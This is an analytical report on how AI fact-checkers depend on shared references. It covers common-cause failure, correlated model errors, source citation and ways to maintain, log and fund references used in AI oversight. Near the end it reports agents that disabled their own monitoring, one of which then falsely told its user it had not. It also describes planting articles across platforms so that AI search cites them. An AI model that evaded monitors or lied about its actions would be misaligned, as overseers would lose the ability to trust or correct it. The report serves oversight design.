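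The counts are a crude guide to truth. Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, so the reward penalizes some true statements for being obscure. Of those with counts of twenty or more, 19% were wrong. Most of these errors probably come from the counting rather than from Wikipedia, because the program ignores how the two terms are related and gives "Booth shot Lincoln" and "Lincoln shot Booth" the same reward.

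Accuracy still rose on questions about the least popular quarter of subjects, by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the most popular quarter. The answer-key reward may explain part of the gain on obscure subjects, since it still favours a correct answer whose sentence has a low count.

These tests didn't isolate recent changes, which are a harder case. If a country elected a new president after the snapshot, a sentence naming the new president would probably lose 0.2, while one naming the old president would gain 0.1. Updating the snapshot would help only gradually, because the new president's name would have to appear twenty times near the country's name before the reward turned positive.

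## How the maintainers compare, and what happens when checkers share a reference

In six of these eight cases, anyone who disputes an entry has to appeal to the people who control it.

| Reference | Who can change it | What prompts an update | Who hears an appeal | Who pays | Are changes public? | Documented fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA answer key | OpenAI; Google for its own version | An audit | The same company | OpenAI and Google | Google published its version and method | Wrong, ambiguous and contested entries |
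| English Wikipedia | Almost anyone; experienced editors on some disputed pages | An editor notices a problem | Other editors | Mostly donors | Yes, every edit | Contradictions, contested wording |
| Croatian Wikipedia, until 2020 | In practice, one group of administrators | An edit the group allowed | The same group | Mostly donors | Yes, every edit | Capture |
| Grokipedia | xAI's model Grok | Suggestions and mass rewrites | Grok | xAI | Partly | Invented and stale claims |
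| Fact-checkers' verdicts | Each organisation's editors | A new claim or a reported error | The same editors | Meta, donors, endowments | Corrections are | Uneven coverage |
| Clinical guidelines | Expert panels | A review date or new evidence | The same panel | Medical societies, governments | Each new version is | Staleness |
| CDC vaccine page | Health department appointees | A political decision | The same department | Taxpayers | The text is, the decision was not | Close to capture |
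| Google search results | Site owners write, Google ranks | New pages and ranking changes | Nobody, for a checker's developer | Advertisers | Pages are, the ranking method is not | Old pages, propaganda on thinly covered subjects |

### Open editing and closed authorship

A public record of changes helps an auditor, but it didn't protect Croatian Wikipedia, which logged every edit just as the English edition does. The English edition also has many editors with opposing politics who can undo each other's work. For an openly edited reference, the number of independent people who can reverse a change is a better guide to reliability than whether a log exists.

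Closed authors make both good and bad changes faster. Google's researchers dropped 145 doubtful questions from SimpleQA without persuading anyone outside the company, and Kennedy's appointees needed only one employee to publish their vaccine page. English Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, spent two months debating the title of one article. This slow process delays corrections to an open reference, but it also makes the reference hard to rewrite on purpose. For a checker that runs for years with little supervision, resistance to deliberate changes probably matters more than fast correction, because accidental errors are scattered over many subjects, while a deliberate change targets a claim that somebody wants people to believe.

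Most of these references change when somebody notices a problem, which works well only for subjects with many readers. Clinical guidelines are the exception, since many have a planned review date that a program can check. Grokipedia has no such date, so a checker that relied on it in 2026 received no warning that updates had stopped for five months. Living guidelines combine scheduled reviews with changes made when somebody notices a problem, but few organisations can afford the staff.

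A maintainer also has more reason to be careful if its users can leave. Doctors could replace the CDC's vaccine advice but not its outbreak reports. A developer can replace Google with another search engine, although the replacement will index many of the same pages. Wikipedia is the easiest to leave, because anyone may copy the text and maintain it differently. Grokipedia started partly as a copy of Wikipedia, so a developer who switches between the two may avoid fewer errors than expected.

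### Why a second checker may add little

A developer who doesn't trust one checker can run two and accept a claim only if both approve it. This helps if the two make different mistakes. If both check claims against the same false statement, they will probably both be wrong.

Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give the example of two pressure sensors connected to one pipe fitting. If the fitting clogs, neither sensor detects the high pressure. They distinguish the root cause (the clog) from the coupling factor, which is what the sensors share (the fitting). With two fact-checkers, the root cause is the false statement and the coupling factor is that both read it.

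The most widely used way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides each component's failures into independent ones and ones with a common cause, and $\beta$ is the share with a common cause. Suppose each checker gives the wrong verdict with probability $p$. The probability that all $n$ checkers are wrong about the same claim is then approximately

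$$\beta p + \big[(1-\beta)\,p\big]^n$$

Only the second term shrinks as the developer adds checkers. If each checker is wrong 5% of the time and 40% of its errors come from the shared reference, the first term is 2%:

| Number of checkers | All wrong, if errors are independent | All wrong, if 40% of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.013% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 2.0% |

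Neither adding checkers nor changing the voting rule can bring the last column below 2%, because in this model a common cause makes every component fail at once.

The shared errors also make the checkers look better than they are. Two independent checkers would agree on 90.5% of claims, and 0.28% of their agreed verdicts would be wrong. The two that share a reference would agree on about 94% of claims, and about 2.2% of their agreed verdicts would be wrong. A developer who judged quality by agreement would prefer the pair that shares a reference, even though its agreed verdicts are wrong eight times as often.

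Forty per cent is high by engineering standards. A checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives sensors a $\beta$ between 1% and 10%, and an older checklist from 1987 gives about 30% for the worst design. With a $\beta$ of 10%, two checkers would both be wrong on 0.7% of claims. Even at values like these, common causes matter in practice. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, reports that an increased potential for common-cause failures often contributes substantially to the risk from a fault at a plant.

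Two programs that look up the same encyclopedia article have more in common than most pairs of sensors, though. Better software also raises $\beta$. Suppose a developer cuts both checkers' independent errors from 3% of claims to 0.5%, while the reference stays wrong on 2%. Each checker's total error rate halves, from 5% to 2.5%, but $\beta$ rises to 80% and both are still wrong together on 2.0% of claims.

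The model is slightly too pessimistic about cases where Wikipedia contradicts itself. One checker may find the wrong article and the other the right one, and their disagreement would reveal the problem.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Checkers with separate references can also fail together, because the language models inside them can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models from different companies.

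Some of this agreement arises because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, but shared errors affect a vote the same way whatever their cause. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

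The loss can be expressed as a number of independent votes. If the errors of $n$ models have an average correlation of $\rho$, their votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. However many models vote, this never exceeds $1/\rho$.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to the last step of a fact-checker. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The errors of the two checkers in the 5% example happen to have the same correlation, but Kohli's models didn't consult a reference.

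*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.59, between the errors of different models' single guesses at unknown quantities. At that level, 30 guesses are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

Using stronger models doesn't make judges' errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. Ten judges built from small open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

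### Faulty keys also look like shared errors

All these studies count a model as wrong when it disagrees with a key, and keys contain mistakes. If two good models both give the right answer to a question with a bad key, the researchers record a shared error. Suppose the models err independently with probability $a$ on yes-or-no questions, and a share $e$ of the key is wrong. Each model disagrees with the key on a share $m = a + e - 2ae$ of the questions, and the measured correlation is

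$$\rho = \frac{e(1-e)(1-2a)^2}{m(1-m)}$$

With $a$ at 5% and $e$ at 3%, this gives 0.33, even though the models' real errors are independent. The effect is largest for accurate models, because faulty entries make up more of their apparent mistakes. It could explain part of the finding that better models share more errors.

Hossain and colleagues tested for this by reversing up to 10% of the labels, which raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they used the ten weak judges, which were already wrong more than a third of the time. For the three frontier models, an answer key with about 5% wrong labels would be enough to produce the entire correlation of 0.56. On a second dataset, where the same three models were right only 71% of the time, their errors correlated at 0.60. Label errors could explain that correlation only if about a quarter of the labels were wrong, so at least some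 of the dependence is probably real.

Choosing models that differ from each other helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's. The most different pairs still shared errors beyond chance, but about half as many as the most similar pairs. Hossain and colleagues raised the number of effective votes to 3.8 by adding five small models, which were often wrong, to six frontier ones. That panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies on their own.

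### Where AI answers get their evidence

Measurements suggest that AI products cite a fairly wide range of websites, which limits how many people an error on any one of them would reach. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The 25 most cited websites received 23.8% of all citations. Wikipedia received the most, about 3.6%, and the government sites among the 25 together received about 8%. In another sample, reported in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), 200 websites received about a third of the citations.

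Different products also rely on different sites. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, studied ten Chinese and Western AI search products in March 2026. Each product's top 20 sites accounted for 20.5% to 70.8% of its citations, but two products shared only about seven of those 20 on average. Google's product and Grok were much closer, sharing eight of their top ten.

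Some products favour sites their own company controls. Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to sites owned by Baidu, nearly 14 times the share those sites received from the other products. If a checker were built on Wenxin, Baidu would both choose the evidence and run many of the sites that supply it.

Low overlap offers less protection than it appears to, because one person can publish the same claim on many sites. Liu and colleagues invented a concept and posted articles about it on nine publishing platforms. Within a week, eight of the ten products had cited the articles. When the articles instead took a position on a subject that people already discussed online, only three products cited them. As with the Pravda network, much of the effect came from the lack of competing pages.

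Concentrating citations on a few websites also has an advantage. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran detection software on the cited pages it could read and classified about 16% as AI-written. The 25 most cited websites received nearly a quarter of the citations but had only 2.9% of the AI-written pages. A developer who spread a checker's searches over more obscure sites to make it independent would therefore bring in more machine-written text, some of it based on the same original pages.

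### When the model has already read the reference

A checker may share its reference with the model it checks. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose training data includes a copy of English Wikipedia that ends in March 2023. FActScore uses a copy from 1 April 2023, so it would compare Olmo 3's claims with almost the same Wikipedia text the model learned from.

Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks made up only 0.04% of Olmo 3's training text, but a model can retain a lot from a small share. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found that open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could recall roughly half of the subjects sampled from Wikipedia. Larger models presumably recall more.

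Semnani and colleagues give an example of an error that a model could pick up this way. François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in Wikipedia dates the title to 1492, the year he was born. If a model has learned the table's date and the checker retrieves that table, the checker marks the model's answer of 1492 as supported. It marks another model's correct answer, 1515, as refuted.

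Suppose a checker uses Wikipedia to judge a model's answers on 10,000 yes-or-no claims, and Wikipedia is wrong about 300 of them. The model has learned half of those errors and knows the truth about the other half. It also makes 97 mistakes on claims where Wikipedia is right. The checker then approves 150 false answers and flags 247 answers, of which 150 are true and 97 are false. The reported and real error rates are both 2.47%, because the 150 false answers the checker approved offset the 150 true answers it flagged. Anyone who verified only the total would conclude that the checker worked perfectly, although it had misjudged 300 answers. If the model's errors had been independent of Wikipedia's, only about seven false answers would have passed.

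A second Wikipedia-based checker would approve the same 150 falsehoods. A judge that answers from memory might also approve them if it learned from the same text. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they approved wrong answers they would also have given. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy.

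### Does a popular reference get corrected faster?

The best argument for a shared reference is that more users find more errors, and one correction then fixes the error in every checker at once. Eight obscure references might each contain mistakes that nobody reads closely enough to notice.

To make up for the lost independence, the extra attention would have to remove about 92% of the shared reference's errors. Two checkers with separate references and independent 5% error rates are both wrong on 0.25% of claims. For the pair with a shared reference to match that, the errors from that reference would have to fall from 2% of claims to about 0.16%. English Wikipedia probably gets more attention than any other reference here, and after more than twenty years 3.3% of its statements still contradicted another Wikipedia statement. That makes a 92% reduction hard to believe, though it doesn't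 prove that attention has little effect, because nobody knows what the figure would be with fewer readers.

Wide use does seem to help people find faults in a reference. SimpleQA was used widely enough that a competitor spent time repairing it. Journalists reported the new wording on the CDC's vaccine page almost immediately because so many parents and doctors relied on the old wording. A similar change to a minor agency's website might have gone unnoticed for months.

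But finding a fault often didn't lead to a correction. The people who spotted the errors on the CDC page and in Grokipedia had no power to fix them. English Wikipedia is the only reference in the table where people who find errors can usually fix them, so the argument for sharing a reference is strongest there.

Even there, if an editor corrected the Châtellerault table today, FActScore's snapshot and Olmo 3's training data would both still contain the old date.

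## Maintaining the reference in systems that oversee AI

Most tests of fact-checkers don't record the date for which each verdict holds, so nobody can tell later whether the checker or the answer key is out of date. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) presents JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese test that specifies this date, which sources may count as evidence, and how much each claim matters to the question. Anyone who builds a verification layer, the part of an AI oversight system that checks a model's claims before people or other systems rely on them, faces the same decisions.

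### Dated labels and an allowlist

Niwa and colleagues took 85 questions based on misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. Eleven models generated 170 answers, which yielded 1,913 usable claims. Three professional annotators judged whether the evidence supported or refuted each claim on the day the team collected it. They also noted whether each claim answered the question directly or only added background.

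The annotators could use only pages from an allowlist of 1,397 domains. Niwa and colleagues relied on four other institutions instead of rating the sites themselves. Japan's domain registry issues certain addresses, such as those ending in go.jp, only to verified organisations. The newspaper publishers' association holds its members to editorial standards, and the Tokyo Stock Exchange has rules on what listed companies may announce. Japanese Wikipedia's editors had accepted each of the remaining sites as a source at least twice.

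This way of building an allowlist is easy to defend and to copy in another country, but it vets whole domains rather than individual pages. The annotators drew more of their evidence pages from Japan's health ministry than from any other domain. An American allowlist built the same way would still have included the CDC's vaccine page after the page changed.

The conditions of the test changed the results a lot. The scores below are macro F1 over three labels (supported, refuted and not enough information):

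| What the six models received | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.444 | 0.600 |
| The claim and the passage that settles it | 0.691 | 0.770 |
| The claim and up to ten web pages | 0.458 | 0.705 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models tripled when they had to find the right passage themselves. A developer who tested them only with that passage supplied would have thought them nearly interchangeable.

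All four open models did worse when shown the original question and the full answer. One marked 93% of claims as supported, up from 54%, although it was told to judge only the one claim. This is a serious fault in a verification layer, because a fluent answer ends up being used as evidence for its own claims.

Every model was also less accurate on the claims that answered the question directly. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, 74.6%, but got only 67.0% of those claims right, while GPT-5.1 got 70.7%. Stating the reference time made a statistically significant difference for only three of the six models, so although dating a reference is necessary, some checkers will ignore the date.

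### The yearly bill for 100,000 claims

The answers to 39 of the 85 questions (46%) could change over time, 21 of them within a year and the other 18 more slowly. Checking each claim cost about $7.50, which paid three people for a total of nine minutes of work.

Suppose a developer maintains a reference of 100,000 claims with the same mix and pays the same price:

| What people recheck | Checks per year | Cost per year |
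|---|---|---|
| Every claim once a year | 100,000 | $750,000 |
| Only changeable claims, once a year | 45,900 | $344,000 |
| Fast-changing claims every three months, slower ones yearly | 120,000 | $900,000 |
| Fast-changing claims monthly, slower ones yearly | 317,600 | $2.4 million |

Questions drawn from social media rumours may change at a different rate from the claims in another reference. Rechecking should also cost less than checking from scratch, because the annotator can start from the old evidence. But specialist subjects would cost far more. The Spanish researchers who looked for expired medical recommendations spent about ten hours on each one, which would cost more than $500 at the Japanese contractor's hourly rate.

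A leading AI developer could easily afford any row of this table, but most of the organisations that maintain references today could not.

### Background checks on sources

A media background check is a short profile that describes who owns and funds an outlet, which way it leans and which fact-checks it has failed. It provides more information than an allowlist, which only admits or rejects a site. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) proposed having models write these profiles.

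Models aren't yet good at maintaining the reference. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) collected 21,921 documents about 200 outlets and compared model-written profiles of the outlets with those written by volunteers at Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website. The models' profiles matched only 24% to 30% of the facts in the volunteers' versions, and access to the documents barely helped. Most of the models were small or old, so current ones may do better.

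Results were worst for local newspapers, because little has been written about them. The only information one model could provide about The Jackson Sun was that there was no public record of it failing a fact-check. That could mean the paper is accurate or that nobody has checked it.

Even good profiles can raise or lower a checker's accuracy, depending on how it uses them. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, searched Google for 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had already rated. GPT-4 judged that the results for 611 of them, about 19%, included pages on both sides. The researchers then gave three open models the most relevant passages and asked for a direct answer. Attaching the volunteers' profile of each source raised accuracy by about one to two points. Using the profiles to rank credible sources higher lowered it by about three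 points, and removing the least credible sources made almost no difference.

According to the researchers, this is because the most credible outlet often lacks the relevant evidence. The profile therefore works better as a note next to the evidence than as a filter. Adding AI-written profiles for outlets the volunteers hadn't covered brought no clear further gain.

Both studies treated the volunteers' profiles as correct. A checker that uses these profiles relies on an additional reference with its own maintainer and mistakes.

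### Review dates and a "contested" verdict

The easiest safeguard is to store every entry with the date it describes and a date for its next review. Medicine already does this, and maintainers can set the review interval from data on how quickly entries go out of date. Once the review date passes, the checker should return "not enough information" until someone reviews the entry.

Review dates work for gradual change but not for a page that an official rewrites overnight. They also depend on someone doing the reviews. If funding for the reviews runs out, more and more verdicts become "not enough information", which is accurate but not very useful.

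The usual three labels also can't express disagreement among informed people, which a "contested" verdict would address. Even in JSFactCheckBench, when some annotators found a claim supported and others found it refuted, a majority vote normally decided the label, which hid the disagreement.

Anyone persistent enough might get a settled fact labelled contested. To guard against this, the maintainer could apply the label only if at least two bodies, neither controlling the other, had examined the evidence and published reasons for opposite conclusions. The verdict would name both bodies and their funders. The dispute over cognitive behavioural therapy for ME/CFS qualifies under this rule because the British and German institutes each appraised the trials. The CDC's new wording on autism doesn't, because it wasn't based on a new study.

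Under this rule, a rich campaign could still set up an institute to publish its dissent, and a lone researcher who is right would have to wait for a second body to agree. People would also argue about which bodies count, as Wales and Wikipedia's editors did over Gaza. But that question is narrower than whether the claim is true, and a maintainer can decide it once for many claims.

### Sending disagreements to people

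A verification layer could check every claim against two references and send it to a person whenever the references disagree. This reduces common-cause failure, provided the references aren't copied from the same source.

If each reference is independently wrong on a share $e$ of yes-or-no claims, they disagree on

$$2e(1-e)$$

With $e$ at 3% and 10,000 claims a day, the two references would disagree on 582 claims a day. At the Japanese price, settling these would take people 87 hours a day and cost about $1.6 million a year. Both references would be wrong on the same claim only about nine times a day, compared with 300 errors a day for either one alone.

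Reviewers could easily be swamped, as happened at the US National Vulnerability Database. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs this database, which adds details such as severity scores to public reports of software flaws. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to a security executive quoted in Underhill's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026). A backlog built up from early 2024. In April 2026, NIST computer scientist Harold Booth said the ability to keep up was "just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

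NIST then stopped trying to analyse everything. SecurityWeek reported that it now prioritises flaws that attackers are known to exploit and aims to analyse them within one day. NIST (2026) announced that backlogged entries from before March 2026 would go into a category called "Not Scheduled".

An overseer of AI could do the same by reviewing the most dangerous disagreements first and marking the rest as unreviewed. Reviewers would also have less work because models repeat themselves, so one decision can settle every later answer that contains the same claim. But an AI developer would have to guess which disagreements are most dangerous, because nobody has a list of the most harmful false claims comparable to NIST's list of flaws that attackers are using.

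### Change logs and alerts

A public log of changes would let outsiders notice a rewritten reference without waiting for a review date. Web security has used such logs for years to record digital certificates, which organisations called certificate authorities issue to confirm who controls a web address. Many browsers refuse a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two public logs contain it. The owner of an address can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

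Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's best-known addresses without permission. Fina said it was only testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. The system's public logs recorded the certificates, but Cloudflare found out about 18 months after the first was issued, and only because outsiders reported it.

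Cloudflare sells alerts for this problem. Its own system didn't cover numeric addresses like this one. It also produced more alerts than the staff could review, so Cloudflare hadn't switched it on for all its domains. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* describes a later product that leaves out the routine certificates Cloudflare issues itself.

The same approach would suit a checker's reference. The log should contain every change, but only changes that reverse a verdict or affect a high-stakes claim should trigger an alert. A checker could also refuse any text that isn't in the log, as browsers refuse unlogged certificates. Cloudflare called its discovery of the Fina certificates lucky, because most of the software that uses this address doesn't require logging, but Fina had logged them anyway.

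A log can't establish that a change was wrong. The CDC's change was public from the first day, and the new text stayed up.

### Who maintains it, who hears appeals and who pays

An outside maintainer would remove most of the doubt that arises when a company maintains the reference for its own models, as Google does with SimpleQA Verified, but would need money and enough access to see what the models get wrong.

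A company could still pick whichever outside reference gives its model the best score. If a model's score varies between equally good references with a standard deviation of two points, a company that tries five and reports the highest score gains about 2.3 points on average without improving the model. It can't do this if it has to name the reference before running the test, or publish the result for every reference it tried. A regulator or customer could choose the reference instead, but Kennedy's department is also a customer.

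People who find a mistake in the reference need a way to report it. Cloudflare staff misjudged two correct reports sent privately through the company's vulnerability disclosure programme, but replied within 34 minutes to one on a public mailing list. Appeals should therefore be public, and someone who didn't write the disputed entry should decide them.

The main objection to open appeals is that people with a stake in the answer will file most of them, and software can now file thousands. Maintainers can require each appeal to identify a specific error or new evidence. That will stop the appeals made with the least effort, but a language model can produce a plausible-looking case for almost anything, so reviewers will still have to ration their time.

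None of this lasts without steady funding, as the closure of the National Guideline Clearinghouse showed. Congress has been considering the same problem for the programme that gives each publicly known software flaw its identifying number. A proposed amendment would write the US cybersecurity agency's role in the programme into law after a "contracting fiasco" in 2025 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). Officials have objected that fixed rules could make the programme less adaptable (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

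A law would protect the programme from a lapsed contract but not from the government. An endowment would protect it better from the government. If the endowment paid out 4% a year, it would need about $8.6 million to fund the $344,000 schedule and about $22.5 million to fund the $900,000 schedule. However, a maintainer with guaranteed income has less reason to stay useful.

### Which options have been tested

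| Option | Closest test so far | Still only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Dated versions and review dates | NICE's living guidelines, JSFactCheckBench | Verdicts that expire automatically |
| "Contested" verdict | ARCagent's register of disagreements | A rule for which disputes qualify |
| Independent references, with people settling disagreements | Comparisons of Wikipedia's language editions | Daily use with paid reviewers |
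| Change logs with alerts | Web certificates, Wikipedia's edit history | Alerts tied to a checker's verdicts |
| Separate maintainer | Epoch AI's own runs of SimpleQA Verified | An outside body that also writes the answer key |
| Route of appeal | Grokipedia's suggestions, requests to NIST | An independent appeals body |
| Secure funding | FactCheck.org's endowment | An endowed reference for AI oversight |

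These tests measured things like speed, agreement and benchmark accuracy, but none measured whether an AI oversight system let fewer false claims through. Review dates and change logs have the best record and are among the cheapest methods, so a developer should probably start with them.

### Letting AI maintain the reference

Rechecking costs $7.50 a claim, so having a model do it is tempting. NIST is already thinking along these lines. In August 2026 it asked the public how to modernise its database for AI-powered vulnerability research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

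In the experiment with media profiles, Nichols and colleagues told their models to add new information without deleting anything. One profile of a Boston television station then said both that the station had no notable failed fact-checks and that it had been cited for distorting facts. Such contradictions were rare, at three in 108 profiles, and the researchers suggest telling models to remove statements that new evidence contradicts. But this could let anyone who can publish a convincing false page get a true entry deleted.

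People can detect a careless AI maintainer at low cost by spot-checking its entries. If they check 300 randomly chosen entries and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At the Japanese price, this check costs $2,250.

Spot checks will usually miss a small number of deliberate changes. If someone gets the model to alter ten particular entries out of 100,000, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including any of them. AI should therefore search for outdated entries and draft corrections, while people approve every change to the claims that matter most. The drafting model should also come from a different developer than the model being overseen, which reduces the risk of shared mistakes but doesn't eliminate it.

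### When an agent reports on its own work

AI agents also make claims about their own actions, for example that they ran the tests or left a file alone. The reference for these claims is the log, the automatic record of what the agent did, since no encyclopedia can settle them. In most respects the log is an excellent reference, because every entry has a date and software can compare it with the agent's claim using very little computation.

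In October 2026 OpenAI reported two incidents in which its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them. One agent then falsely told the user it hadn't. The company said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

An agent that can change or switch off the software that writes the log is one of the log's maintainers. If it uses that power to hide what it did, it has taken control of the reference meant to check it.

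Denials are the hardest claims to verify, because the evidence for them is the absence of an entry. JSFactCheckBench's annotators marked a claim that something had not been announced as supported if none of the pages they had collected mentioned an announcement. This is reasonable for a weather agency, whose announcements many newspapers report. With an agent's log, the same rule could reward the agent for disabling the log, because the agent could then say it changed nothing and the checker would find no entry that contradicts it.

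A checker should therefore accept a denial only if the log can be shown to be complete for the period. The logging software can make gaps visible by writing an entry every few seconds, even when nothing happens. The log should also be stored on a system the agent has no permission to change. If the log failed, a second record from separate software, such as the history of changes to the code, would help, but a second checker reading the same log would not.

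Even a complete log can't settle every claim an agent makes about itself. It can show that the agent removed a monitor but not whether the agent misunderstood its instructions. OpenAI's *misalignment monitoring* guidance treats a flag as a reason to review what the agent did, not as proof of wrongdoing, and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. Those actions should include any change to the log or the monitoring.
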